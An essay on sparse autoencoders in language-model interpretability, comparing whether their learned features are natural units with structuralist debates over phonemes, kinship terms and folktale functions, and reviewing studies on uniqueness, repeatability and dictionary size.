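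The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same number to all three coefficients doesn't change the activation. For example, the coefficients (2, 0, 0) give 2u₁, which is the point (2, 0). The coefficients (3, 1, 1) give 3u₁ + u₂ + u₃, which is also 2u₁ because u₂ + u₃ equals −u₁. The coefficients (4, 2, 2), (5, 3, 3) and infinitely many others give the same point.

Both (2, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 1) rebuild the activation perfectly, so only the penalty separates them. If λ is 0.4, the penalty is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for the first and 0.4 × 5 = 2 for the second, so training favours the first. TopK with k = 1 rules out the second, but k = 3 allows both and favours neither.

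If the model had all three features active, with strengths 3, 1 and 1, a sparse autoencoder would still identify only the first. The activation alone could not reveal the mistake, so evidence for sparsity, which is an assumption about the model, has to come from elsewhere. Bricken and colleagues cite a long-standing hypothesis that many of the variables behind natural data are sparse, and the few features already known in language models seemed to fit it.

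The same example shows both shrinkage and interference. With λ at 0.4, the loss is lowest when the first latent is 1.8, not 2, because the lower penalty outweighs the small error in the copy. Interference appears when the first two features are both active with strength 1. An encoder that only measures how well the activation matches each direction gets ½, ½ and −1. Setting the negative value to zero leaves the right two features, but at half their true strength.

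Researchers have to choose k or λ without knowing how many features are active in the model, and a bad choice can make the dictionary miss most of them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites a test on artificial data made from 128 known features. TopK autoencoders recovered 98.4% of the features when k was 20, but only 23.4% when it was 50. The researchers could tell that 50 was too high because they knew the true features. With a language model, they would have had two different dictionaries and no known features to check them against.

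### The claim to have found true features

Cunningham and colleagues used the boldest early language in September 2023, when they supposed that each activation in a language model is a sparse combination of unknown "ground truth network features". They wanted a dictionary with a close match for each feature. Earlier experiments and theory had shown that a sparsity penalty can recover such features from data, if the data really is made from them.

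Cunningham and colleagues then tested their dictionaries on two small open models. By an automated score, the latents were easier to interpret than neurons or the directions found by older statistical methods, although this advantage had nearly disappeared by the final layer. They concluded that it was possible to "resolve superposition in language models", but their evidence supports a weaker claim, because a dictionary can be easier to interpret than the alternatives without matching whatever produced the activations.

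Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, were more careful a month later. They studied a model with a single layer of 512 neurons, mostly through a dictionary of 4,096 latents. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the places where the latent was active and 98% of those where it was strongly active. No neuron behaved like this, and the closest one responded to a mixture of languages other than English.

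Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are really composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They called their position agnostic but leaned towards the first answer, because they had trained a second model from a different random starting point and found a very similar Arabic latent in it. The two latents' activity had a correlation of 0.91. This is good evidence that the latent was not an accident of one model, but weaker evidence about how models work, because both models had learned from the same text, and Arabic script stands out in that text whatever a model does with it. Bricken and colleagues recognized this problem and addressed it by removing the latent, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic.

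In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active at a time, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the dictionary's training data contained only text.

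Templeton and colleagues used the word "features" both for the latents and for the concepts that the model was supposed to represent. The shared word makes it easy to overlook that some latents are probably not features of the model. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of 10 million pieces of text, so the model could hardly have been using them.

They also wrote that they had found nowhere near "all the features" in the model. They thought they were probably short by a factor of ten or a hundred or more, and that finding the rest with current methods would take more computing power than training the model had. This estimate treats features as a fixed stock, like undiscovered species, but they questioned in brackets whether that was "even the right frame".

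A month later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published their dictionary for GPT-4. Only 7% of its "latents", the neutral word they preferred, were inactive. They reasoned that an autoencoder must be very large to recover all the relevant features, because language models learn many concepts. They also said that a sparser or more accurate copy was not the goal.

### Weaker and stronger feature hypotheses

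By August 2024 the idea that features were directions had become so familiar that few people spelled out what they meant by it. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, tried to do so. Smith worked on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, but wrote in his own name. He separated three claims:

- The weak hypothesis holds that a network represents some or many of the features it uses as directions.
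- The strong hypothesis holds that it represents all of them, or the vast majority, as directions.
- The monosemanticity assumption holds that each of these directions has a single meaning, which people can understand without looking at the rest of the network.

The last claim doesn't follow from the other two. A computer program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter. A network might likewise give a counter its own direction, but the counter wouldn't represent anything in the text the network was reading, and nobody could interpret it without understanding the procedure it belonged to.

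If the strong hypothesis and the monosemanticity assumption are both true, a long enough list of features would completely describe the network. Smith called this combined view the strong feature hypothesis. He doubted that many researchers would defend it if asked directly, but he thought their plans often relied on it, especially the proposal to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one.

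Smith considered the weak hypothesis well supported, although some readers objected even to that. He argued that finding many features that are directions is little evidence that everything in a network is a direction. He drew a possible exception from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representations. A network that plays chess might represent the board explicitly. It could also have an explicit rule for how knights move, but it would then need a way to apply that rule, and if applying each rule required another rule, the network would need infinitely many. At some point it must act without consulting a rule. Its knowledge of how knights move might be spread over many small mechanisms, in which case no direction would stand for the rule and a list of directions would omit it.

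Structuralism took a similar step from a weak claim to a strong one. Linguists used phonemes to show that part of a language divides neatly into units. When Lévi-Strauss imagined a table of all human customs, he assumed that the rest of culture would divide in the same way, but the success of phonemes was poor evidence for that. A longer list of customs would not have helped either if some of what people know about how to behave can't be listed as units.

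In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that he had been too polite and should have called the strong hypothesis wrong. He asked how a feature understands a concept, if a model understands the concept by activating that feature. He considered this objection fatal to any version of the hypothesis that includes monosemanticity. He also reported that belief in such features, which he called "SAE realism", had become much less common. This is one researcher's impression, and he had an interest in being proved right, but he saw the field up close.

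### How researchers use the method in 2026

Smith added that people still found sparse autoencoders valuable for exploring and debugging models, although he left open whether they were worth the effort of developing them. He now saw them as a useful approximation rather than a way to find the model's real variables. In Householder's terms, he had moved from God's truth towards hocus-pocus.

In the published research of 2026, Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly found researchers using latents to describe what a model represents, predict its behaviour, trace how its parts depend on one another, and change what it does. Some of these uses don't require latents to be natural units. For instance, one system improves multilingual search by removing information that marks a document's language, so that a question in one language can find an answer in another. Another project tries to strengthen the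 same kind of information to make a model reply in a chosen language. Either could succeed using a direction that was convenient but not a natural unit.

The survey covers published studies, not the private work of AI companies. Lamsiyah and colleagues also define success more cautiously than the early papers did. They separate four results that earlier work often treated as one: recovering a known structure, finding latents that people can interpret, identifying what the model computes, and being useful for a task. A dictionary may achieve any of these without the others.

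Newer methods look for different kinds of unit. Transcoders have a sparse layer like an autoencoder's, but they predict a model component's output from its input. Other methods organise their latents at several scales, from broad to narrow, or look for flat or curved surfaces instead of single directions. Some account for how activations change through a text. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that each choice changes what counts as a candidate unit. Two teams could therefore both report finding features in 2026 and mean quite different things.

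### Lévi-Strauss's three checks

Lévi-Strauss named economy, unity of solution and reconstruction as three principles for checking an analysis. The loss used in dictionary learning happens to resemble two of them. Its sparsity penalty favors economy, and its reconstruction error measures how closely the features reproduce the model's activity. Nothing in the loss corresponds to unity of solution.

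The match on economy is only partial. Training penalizes a sparse autoencoder for each latent it uses on a given activation, but not for extra latents in the dictionary. The Oedipus table instead kept the total number of units small, with only four columns for the whole story. Bricken and colleagues did try to measure overall economy by calculating the total information needed to describe both the autoencoder and the data, hoping that the best dictionary would have the lowest total. They gave up on this measure because it generally failed to track how interpretable the latents seemed to them.

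Lévi-Strauss wanted to reconstruct the whole from a fragment, as in predicting a missing episode of a myth, and later stages from earlier ones. Reconstruction is an easier test for a sparse autoencoder, because the encoder receives the whole activation before the decoder rebuilds it. Transcoders come closer to his second requirement.

Autoencoders have the advantage that researchers can quantify their success, whereas nobody could have said what percentage of the Oedipus myth the four columns explained. But the score depends heavily on the measure. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with copies from their largest autoencoder, the copies scored 98.2% on one common measure. That measure compares the copies with activations set to zero, which damages a model so badly that even poor copies score well. By the researchers' preferred measure, GPT-4 with the copies predicted text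 only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an autoencoder has infinitely many latents, one for every possible activation. It would reconstruct each activation perfectly using a single latent, so no autoencoder could do better on sparsity or reconstruction, yet they call the result "completely structure-less and uninteresting". It has no unity of solution, because no latent covers more than one activation. The equivalent for Oedipus would be a table with a separate column for every event. Only the limit that researchers set on the dictionary's size prevents this. The loss also does nothing to connect one layer's dictionary with the next layer's, even though Templeton and colleagues believe that many features are spread across layers. Nor does it guarantee that a second training run on the same activations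 would produce the same dictionary.

The biggest difference from Lévi-Strauss's method is that dictionary learning follows an explicit procedure. His readers could disagree with a column, but they couldn't repeat the steps that produced it. Gao and colleagues published their code along with autoencoders for open models, so anyone with enough computing power can rerun the method, change one setting, and see which latents still appear. Outsiders can't do this for Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4, because only the companies that built them have access to the activations.

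Even an explicit procedure leaves some choices to the analyst. Templeton and colleagues admitted that they did not know how to balance accuracy against sparsity, or how to recognise a good balance. When they tried a different sparsity penalty, the numerical scores improved but the latents became harder to interpret, for reasons they couldn't identify, and they counted the attempt as a failure.

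## Whether the same material allows only one decomposition

Two linguists can study the same language and list different phonemes, and two training runs on the same activations can produce different dictionaries. Disagreements like these support a general argument against claims to have found natural units:

1. Several decompositions fit the data equally well.
2. Nothing else in the data favours one of them.
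3. So a good fit cannot show that any one of them is the system's own.

Even when several decompositions fit the same material, the system may actually use one of them, just as one of three suspects may be guilty when the evidence fits them all. But an analyst who presents one as a discovery needs a reason beyond fit for choosing it. Answering the argument requires either showing that only one decomposition fits or finding evidence that distinguishes between those that do.

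Two analyses that differ only in labelling are the same decomposition. Peterson and Fillmore point out in *The Theory of Phonemic Analysis* that if two linguists use different symbols for the same sounds, a rule can translate one set into the other. They trace substantive differences to the assumptions behind each analysis.

### Mandarin consonants

The best-known case comes from *The Non-uniqueness of Phonemic Solutions of Phonetic Systems* (Chao, 1934). Mandarin has three consonants made near the hard palate, spelled j, q and x in the standard romanisation. They occur only before a vowel like the one in "see" or the one in French "tu", or before the matching glides. Three other series of consonants never occur in these positions: the velars (made further back), the dentals (made at the teeth) and the retroflexes (made with the tongue curled back).

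Linguists usually assign sounds that never occur in the same position to a single phoneme, as they do with the slightly different p sounds in "pin" and "spin". Under that rule, the Mandarin palatal consonants can be grouped with any of three other series of consonants. The substitution test can't be used to choose among these groupings, because it only works on sounds that can occur in the same position in a word.

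*Mandarin fricatives redux* (Lu 2013) describes the long dispute that followed. Chao favoured the velars, partly because of a word game in which speakers insert extra sounds into a syllable, turning "ma" into "mai-ka" but "ling" into "lyai-jing", with a palatal in place of the k. Critics answered that such pairs might be left over from an older pronunciation. Other linguists chose the dentals, and one argued for deriving some palatals from velars and others from dentals, as had happened historically. Still others treated the palatals as separate phonemes. *'Non-uniqueness' Dies Hard* (Fu 1982) applied newer tools to the problem, including a formal measure of simplicity, and concluded that it was still unresolved after almost half a century.

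Chao also asked how finely to divide speech sounds. Duanmu's *From non-uniqueness to the best solution in phonemic analysis* illustrates the choice with ten syllables: pa, ta, ka, ha, sa, pha, tha, kha, tsa and tsha. A coarse analysis treats "tsh" as one consonant. It needs ten consonants, but every syllable is one consonant and a vowel. A fine analysis splits "tsh" into t, s and h. It needs only five consonants, but a syllable can begin with as many as three. Both analyses cover all ten syllables without error. In Chao's view, phonemic analysis serves several purposes, and each may favour a different solution.

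Duanmu thinks this is giving up too early. He compares four analyses of the Chinese spoken in Chengdu. One has 19 phonemes, with up to six in a syllable, and another has 46, with at most three in a syllable. He prefers the one with 46, partly because it makes rhymes easy to describe. "Man" and "luan" rhyme in Chinese because both end in "an". An analysis that treats the "ua" of "luan" as a single vowel has no unit for the part the two words share.

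Rhyme is good evidence, because poets were rhyming long before anyone counted phonemes. But a linguist still has to decide how to weigh a simple account of rhyme against a short list of consonants. Small choices in transcription can also change the analysis. Duanmu writes the Chengdu word for "sharp" without a glide after its palatal consonant, because no Chengdu word depends on whether that glide is present. Apart from tone, the word then differs from those for "praise" and "dry" only in its first consonant, so the palatals contrast with both dentals and velars. Writing the glide would bring back Chao's puzzle.

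### Four kinship terms

Anthropologists took distinctive features from linguistics and applied them to words for relatives. The method, componential analysis, defines related words by the smallest set of contrasts that tells them apart. *Componential Analysis*, an encyclopedia entry, dates its first use in ethnography to Ward Goodenough's 1951 study of kinship in Truk, a group of Pacific islands. In *Conversation on Cognitive Anthro with C. O. Frake* (Cole, Dore and colleagues, 1977), the anthropologist Charles Frake recalls that he and others wanted an "objective, replicable, scientific" way to study meaning, and that they began with kinship because it seemed easy at the time.

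In 1964 Robbins Burling, another anthropologist, borrowed Householder's joke about God's truth and hocus-pocus for the title of an article on the method. Earlier writers had noticed that a set of terms could be analyzed in more than one way. Burling complained that nobody had considered how many analyses were logically possible, or what that number implied for claims about how people think.

Even four terms, such as "father", "mother", "son" and "daughter", allow many decompositions. There are 7 ways to split them into two groups, of which 4 set one term apart from the rest and 3 make two pairs. An analyst can use any selection of these splits. A selection tells all the terms apart if every two terms fall on opposite sides of at least one split. Of the 128 possible selections, including the empty one, 96 do this. With five terms there are 15 splits, and 31,692 of the 32,768 selections tell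 all the terms apart.

These totals exaggerate the problem, since only 19 of the 96 have no redundant splits. Of those 19, only 3 use just two splits, the smallest possible number, and each uses a different pair of the columns below.

| | Male? | Parent? | Father or daughter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Father** | yes | yes | yes |
| **Mother** | no | yes | no |
| **Son** | yes | no | no |
| **Daughter** | no | no | yes |

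The four terms alone give no reason to reject the last column, though nearly everyone would consider it contrived and choose sex and generation. The reason comes from other words, since the contrast between male and female also separates "uncle" from "aunt" and "brother" from "sister". Economy narrowed 96 analyses to 3, and only evidence from outside the original four terms could narrow them further. Anthropologists could also, for instance, run experiments on how people judge kinship terms.

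Dell Hymes and Frake commented on Burling's article in the same journal, and Burling replied. He said that analyses that allowed no alternatives would prove him wrong. He admired Goodenough's work on Truk because it covered a whole system, but he wanted supporters of componential analysis to cover whole systems other than kinship, not just small examples such as the difference between coins and bills or between books and magazines. He still credited the method with "limited but real value".

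### Two training runs on one model

Researchers can directly test whether a sparse autoencoder's decomposition is unique by training it twice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained autoencoders on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, which determines their starting weights.

Latents come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them using the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each latent in one dictionary its own partner in the other and makes the average similarity of the pairs as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoders' weights and once on the decoders' directions. A latent counted as shared only if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. A similarity of 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, so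 0.7 allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees.

In dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents met this standard. In dictionaries of about 33,000 latents for Pythia 160M, a far smaller model, 42% did. The shared fraction barely changed when Paulo and Belrose instead compared each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary.

The design of the autoencoder mattered much more. Autoencoders trained with a sparsity penalty agreed more often than those using TopK, even at the same level of sparsity. TopK avoids shrinkage but apparently makes the results less repeatable. Larger dictionaries and more latents active at a time reduced agreement, while longer training improved it. Earlier studies found that over 90% of latents recurred in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, but they used smaller dictionaries and a sparsity penalty.

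Chance cannot explain why about 39,000 latents recurred. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a random direction would almost certainly have no match at a cosine similarity of 0.7, even among 131,000 candidates. Something in the model, the data or the method made these latents recur.

The other 70% are harder to interpret. Two dictionaries can differ because they are rival ways of dividing the same material, as in the Mandarin case, or because each is an incomplete list, as when two birdwatchers who agree on what a species is record different ones in the same forest. Some of the evidence fits the incomplete-list explanation. One run on Pythia found a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Given a short description of it, another language model predicted when it was active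 with 86.5% accuracy. Its assigned partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to single characters or small groups of them inside longer words. The second run had apparently missed a pattern that people can recognise.

But if incomplete lists were the whole explanation, every latent should eventually have a partner as more runs are added. Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, and about 35% of latents still appeared in only one of them. That share was falling slowly as runs were added, and the best fit to the trend implied that some latents would never have a partner, though nine runs are too few to be sure. Larger dictionaries should also overlap more as they come closer to a complete list, but they overlapped less. This could be because larger dictionaries include more features from a vast stock of rare ones. Consistent with that, the most frequently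 active latents tended to have partners in all eight other runs and the rarest tended to have none, although the pattern was uneven in between.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a full list of the features a model truly uses. Their results justify this conclusion for a whole dictionary from a single run, but cast less doubt on particular latents that appear in every run.

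### When a sparse description is unique

Structuralists had no theorem stating when a myth or a set of kinship terms allows only one analysis. Mathematicians have proved such theorems for sparse combinations of directions, and the simplest has a short proof.

Suppose every activation combines at most k directions from a known dictionary. If two different combinations gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero, with coefficients that are not all zero. If no set of 2k or fewer directions can cancel in this way, each activation has only one such decomposition. Mathematicians call the size of the smallest set that can cancel the spark of the dictionary, so the condition is that the spark must exceed 2k.

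The three directions set 120 degrees apart in a plane illustrate the condition. They sum to zero and no two lie on the same line, so the spark is 3. If only one feature is active at a time, 2k is 2, which is less than the spark, so the description is unique. If two can be active, 2k is 4 and uniqueness is no longer guaranteed. For example, the coefficients (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) give the same point. Banning negative coefficients would restore uniqueness in this example.

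In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) use the spark condition to explain why sparse autoencoders might work. They consider a network that learns to classify things whose labels depend on a few hidden variables at a time. They prove that if the network has enough dimensions and the spark condition holds, the best possible network keeps enough information to recover every hidden variable. They also cite Hillar and Sommer, who extended uniqueness results to cases where the dictionary has to be found from the data.

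A unique answer can still be hard to find. Zhou and Klindt tested their theory on artificial data that met the condition. A method trained with the true values of the hidden variables recovered them almost perfectly. Dictionary learning, trained without those values, reached a correlation of about 0.86 with them when only one variable was active at a time and did notably worse as more became active.

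The theorems also assume that the data came from a sparse combination of hidden variables, which no uniqueness theorem can prove. Zhou and Klindt call this the largest gap in their account, "perhaps a philosophical question that no amount of data or theory will settle". That may be too pessimistic, since researchers can change a language model and see which descriptions of it predict the effects.

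### Autoencoders built to repeat

Other researchers have tried to use this mathematics to build autoencoders that give the same result every time. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an autoencoder nearly identifiable if separate training runs on unlimited data would produce almost the same dictionary and latent values. They ignore differences in the order of the latents and in whether a direction points forwards or backwards.

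They require matching latent values because two runs could find the same dictionary and still use it differently. They prove that this can happen, and a plane with four directions shows how:

d₁ = (1, 0)

d₂ = (0, 1)

d₃ = (2, 1)/√5

d₄ = (1, 2)/√5

The point (3, 3) equals both 3d₁ + 3d₂ and √5d₃ + √5d₄. Both descriptions are exact and use two latents, so TopK doesn't favor either. The sparsity penalty would be lower for the second, because its coefficients add up to about 4.5 instead of 6. That determines which description the autoencoder uses, but it isn't evidence about which pair the model uses.

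Nelson and colleagues then prove that any two autoencoders will nearly match if their reconstructions are accurate and latents that occur together have nearly perpendicular directions. Latents must also appear in enough different combinations and at enough different strengths. If two latents were always active together, nobody could tell how to separate them. While translating the main parts of the proof into the proof checker Lean, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, they found that one of their assumptions was too weak and replaced it.

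They made three cumulative changes to a standard TopK autoencoder. They allowed latents to take negative values, added a penalty when latents that might occur together had overlapping directions, and had the encoder select latents over several steps. They then measured how well separate runs agreed, first on artificial data made from 4,096 known directions and then on activations from Pythia 160M. In the table, "active latents" is the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either, and "directions" is the average similarity of paired directions. For both, 1 means perfect agreement.

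| Design | Artificial data: active latents | Artificial data: directions | Pythia: active latents | Pythia: directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.113 | 0.606 | 0.398 | 0.813 |
| With negative values | 0.487 | 0.935 | 0.631 | 0.873 |
| With overlap penalty as well | 0.487 | 0.933 | 0.526 | 0.858 |
| With multistep encoder as well | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.375 | 0.797 |

On artificial data, separate runs of the full design gave almost identical results. On Pythia, its runs agreed with each other less than those of the standard design did, although its reconstructions were the most accurate of the four designs. Allowing negative values, with no other change, gave the highest agreement on Pythia, a score of 0.631. Each run used 40 latents at a time, so two runs shared roughly 31 of the 40, compared with about 23 for standard TopK.

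These scores are not comparable with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found on Pythia. Paulo and Belrose counted latents above a strict similarity threshold, while Nelson and colleagues averaged the similarity of every pair. Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries were also eight times as large.

The gap between the artificial data and Pythia has more than one possible cause. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training failed to find the best solution, and add that the dictionaries may have been too small. Unlike the artificial data, Pythia's activations also may not be sparse combinations of fixed directions. Paulo and Belrose raise the related possibility that, if some of a model's features are not directions, each run might approximate them with a different set of directions.

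Repeatability made little difference to how well the four designs picked out concepts that the researchers had specified in advance, with accuracies between 90.6% and 90.9%. It matters far more to someone who wants to certify that a model has no dangerous features, because a second run might list different features.

### Agreement from a shared bias

Nelson and colleagues call repeatability a "bare minimum" and do not claim that their autoencoders recover a model's true features. They write that if two dictionaries offer different mechanisms for the same behaviour, they cannot both be correct. Chao's coarse and fine analyses suggest an exception for dictionaries that differ only in level of detail, since a chemist who lists molecules and one who lists atoms can both be right. Similarly, a second autoencoder trained on the latents of the first can split some of them into finer ones.

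Agreement is much weaker evidence, because a method can repeat the same mistake. When all three of the 120-degree features are active, a sparse autoencoder can wrongly represent them as one feature, and a thousand training runs could all produce the same error.

Perfect repeatability is also easy to achieve. Principal component analysis, an older statistical method, finds the perpendicular directions along which data varies most. It gives the same answer every time, apart from reversed signs, but hardly anyone considers those directions to be a language model's features. Similarly, if a model often combined features with overlapping directions, the overlap penalty that Nelson and colleagues use could lead every run to the same wrong dictionary.

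Shared starting points can also create agreement. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov paired latents from neighbouring layers in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders, and reported good matches. Paulo and Belrose later learned from DeepMind's researchers that every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same random seed. They think the matches probably depend on that shared seed.

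The linguists in the dispute over Mandarin shared a similar bias. They wanted the shortest possible list of phonemes, and though they argued about which series the palatals belonged to, that preference guaranteed that they would assign them to one. Lu tested this assumption with a different kind of evidence. She played 20 Mandarin speakers in Taiwan artificial sounds that changed in eight steps from s to the palatal x, and compared these with a set that ran from f to s, which are certainly separate phonemes in Mandarin. The listeners treated the two sets similarly. Korean regularly alternates between s and x, and in another experiment Mandarin speakers rated the two sounds as more different than Korean speakers did. Lu concluded that Mandarin speakers need not treat s and x as one phoneme.

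Agreement is more convincing when it comes from sources with different biases. Zhou and Klindt compared individual neurons across four image-recognition networks, some with quite different designs. In all twelve comparisons, the neurons that were easier to interpret tended to have closer counterparts in the other network. The same pattern was weaker in three language models. The relationship was also positive in the brains of two macaques, but it could easily have been due to chance. The different designs make it less likely that one method's quirks produced the matches. But all four image networks had learned from similar pictures, so the doubt about the Arabic latent that recurred in two models applies here too. Running the same method on models with randomised weights can help show how much of the agreement does not come from learning.

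## Whether the units have the right size and shape

Two analysts can agree on every unit and still use units of the wrong size. If both divided English into syllables, they might produce identical lists without noticing that "pin" and "bin" differ in a single sound. Units can also have the wrong shape, because analysts whose method can describe only pairs, or only straight lines, will describe everything as pairs or straight lines. Structuralists argued over both problems, and the argument over size began with Russian folktales.

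### Thirty-one functions

Vladimir Propp, a Russian folklorist, published *Morphology of the Folktale* in 1928, a generation before Lévi-Strauss's paper on myth. He studied wondertales, in which heroes usually need magic to get what they want. He recalled how the work began in the English collection *Theory and History of Folklore*. In one tale, a stepmother sends a girl into the woods, where Frost tries to freeze her but relents because she speaks to him sweetly. In others, a wood goblin or a bear takes Frost's place. The standard Russian collection listed these as separate tales because they had different characters. Propp thought they were the same tale because the characters did the same things.

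Propp called these recurring actions functions, and defined each one by what it contributes to the plot. A suitor who jumps on horseback up to a princess's window performs a difficult task, and so does one who solves her riddle. Flying on an eagle and riding a magic horse both take the hero where his search leads. Propp arrived at 31 functions, which he distributed among seven roles, including the hero, the villain and the donor who provides the magic. A tale can leave out some functions, but the rest appear in a fixed order.

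Lévi-Strauss's bundles group events by meaning and ignore the order of events in the story, whereas two of Propp's functions can be close in meaning but still separate because they play different roles in the plot. Shishkoff (1976), in *The Structure of Fairytales*, describes Propp as mainly interested in how units follow one another, and Lévi-Strauss in how their meanings are related within and across myths.

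### Too small and too large

Lévi-Strauss read Propp after an English translation came out in 1958, and he published a long review in 1960. He was amazed by how much Propp had anticipated, but he thought the functions were the wrong size, some of them too small. He suggested treating the breaking of a prohibition as the reverse of the prohibition itself, and the hero's departure and return as negative and positive forms of one function. A quest, in which the hero pursues something, could be the opposite of a pursuit, in which something chases the hero. If an analyst carried this far enough, Propp's sequence would become a table of a few elements and their transformations, with no order in time.

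Other units were too large. "Villainy" covered kidnapping, spoiling crops and stealing the daylight, and Propp needed 22 subdivisions to connect the function to actual tales. Lévi-Strauss complained that scholars had learned what tales had in common but now had no way to understand how they differed. He also wanted to divide characters, which Propp had treated as variable, into smaller units. He argued that when an eagle and an owl fill the same role in American Indian stories, they contrast as day and night. Together they also contrast with the crow, because they are hunters and it is a scavenger. He concluded that a character is a bundle of distinctive features, like a phoneme in Jakobson's theory.

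Propp answered in 1966, in the Italian edition of his book, protesting that Lévi-Strauss "draws abstractions from my abstractions". He accepted that a battle and a victory might logically form one whole, but he had three reasons for keeping such pairs apart. Different characters can perform the two halves, as when one sets a task and another carries it out. The outcome can also differ, since the true hero completes the task and a false hero fails. And other events can come between the halves. A dragon carries off the princess at the beginning, and she returns only at the end. Merging the halves would hide the order of events, which he considered a very important discovery.

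Propp's reasons are strong because any reader can check them against the tales. They show that merging the pairs loses information, but that information may not matter for every purpose. Someone who wants to know why a people tells stories about eagles, for example, may not need the order of events. Lévi-Strauss also pointed out that Propp had let some functions change places, and he thought a table without time could handle this better. But a table that allows any order predicts less about the next tale.

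Propp wrote that his scheme, like all general concepts, had "no real existence", but he insisted that the structure of the wondertale was a fact. He also used units of more than one size. Hendricks (1982), in *Structure and History in the Semiotics of Myth*, explains that Propp had a finer list of 151 elements for tracing how tales changed over time. For example, Propp counted four elements in "Baba Jaga gives Ivan a horse": the giver (a witch), the giving, the receiver and the gift, of which only the giving is a function.

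In a postscript, Lévi-Strauss said that he had meant his review as a homage and regretted that Propp saw it as "a perfidious attack". Guister (2019), in *The spectre of formalism*, blames part of the quarrel on Propp misunderstanding some of the French. According to Shishkoff, most Soviet folklorists preferred Propp's approach, while others preferred Lévi-Strauss's, and some decided that the two were compatible. If they are, neither man had found the only natural units of stories. Tales may have both an order of events and a set of contrasts, which need different units.

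### Barthes's 561 pieces

In *S/Z* (1970), the French critic Roland Barthes gave up looking for the right size of unit. He divided "Sarrasine", a novella by Honoré de Balzac, into 561 units of reading, which he called lexias and which ranged from a phrase to a paragraph. He read them for five codes, which cover such things as actions, puzzles and cultural references, according to EBSCO's reference article *S/Z by Roland Barthes*. Kirkus Reviews called the pieces "arbitrarily chosen" in its notice of *S/Z*, and Barthes himself admitted that the cutting was arbitrary. He rejected larger blocks because he did not want to build the text up into "an ultimate structure" (quoted in *Defining "Lexia"*).

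This admission protects Barthes's reading as long as his conclusions don't depend on where he cut the text. A meaning could run through many lexias, so the exact boundaries between them mattered little. Barthes also insisted that no one could exhaust the text, but a critic in *State of Criticism* (1981) found that the commentary "looks both exhaustive and official". Numbered lists tend to have this effect, and a dictionary with millions of numbered latents can look just as official.

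### Small dictionaries are incomplete

Researchers choose how many latents a sparse autoencoder has, and that number affects what the latents respond to. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger autoencoder, three latents replaced it, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. Researchers call this feature splitting. If large and small autoencoders differed only in this way, the small ones would describe the same things in less detail, and researchers could safely choose any size.

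Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found further differences. They defined canonical units as units that are unique, complete and atomic. They compared eight autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and two from Gemma Scope with about 16,000 and 33,000.

To test for completeness, they added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, a technique they called stitching. If adding a latent improved the reconstructions, it carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and they called it novel. If adding it made the reconstructions worse, the smaller dictionary already covered the same information, which was now included twice. In that case, they replaced the old latents with their counterparts from the larger dictionary. Testing every combination would have taken too much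 computing power, so they sorted the latents by how similar their directions were to those in the smaller dictionary. For GPT-2, a latent counted as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, a threshold they chose because latents below it tended to improve the reconstructions.

In the second-smallest dictionary, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) had no close match in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smallest dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose 0.589 above its usual level, and the larger one's rose 0.293. This suggests that the smaller dictionary had missed the phrase rather than covering it with a broader latent. Different random seeds probably explain little of the mismatch, since small GPT-2 dictionaries mostly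 agree from one run to the next.

Leask and colleagues moved gradually from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288 by adding novel latents and swapping the others. On average, both kinds of change improved the reconstructions at each stage, so none of the smaller dictionaries was complete.

### Breaking up "Einstein"

Some latents in the larger dictionaries closely resembled two or more latents in a smaller one. Feature splitting cannot explain this, since it predicts that larger dictionaries will have narrower latents, not combinations. Leask and colleagues therefore tested whether latents have parts. They trained a second autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of 49,152 GPT-2 latents instead of on activations. It had 2,304 latents and described each original latent with about four of them.

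| Original latent | Some of the parts |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, words starting with a capital E |
| Rugby | sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R |
| Android, the operating system | mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

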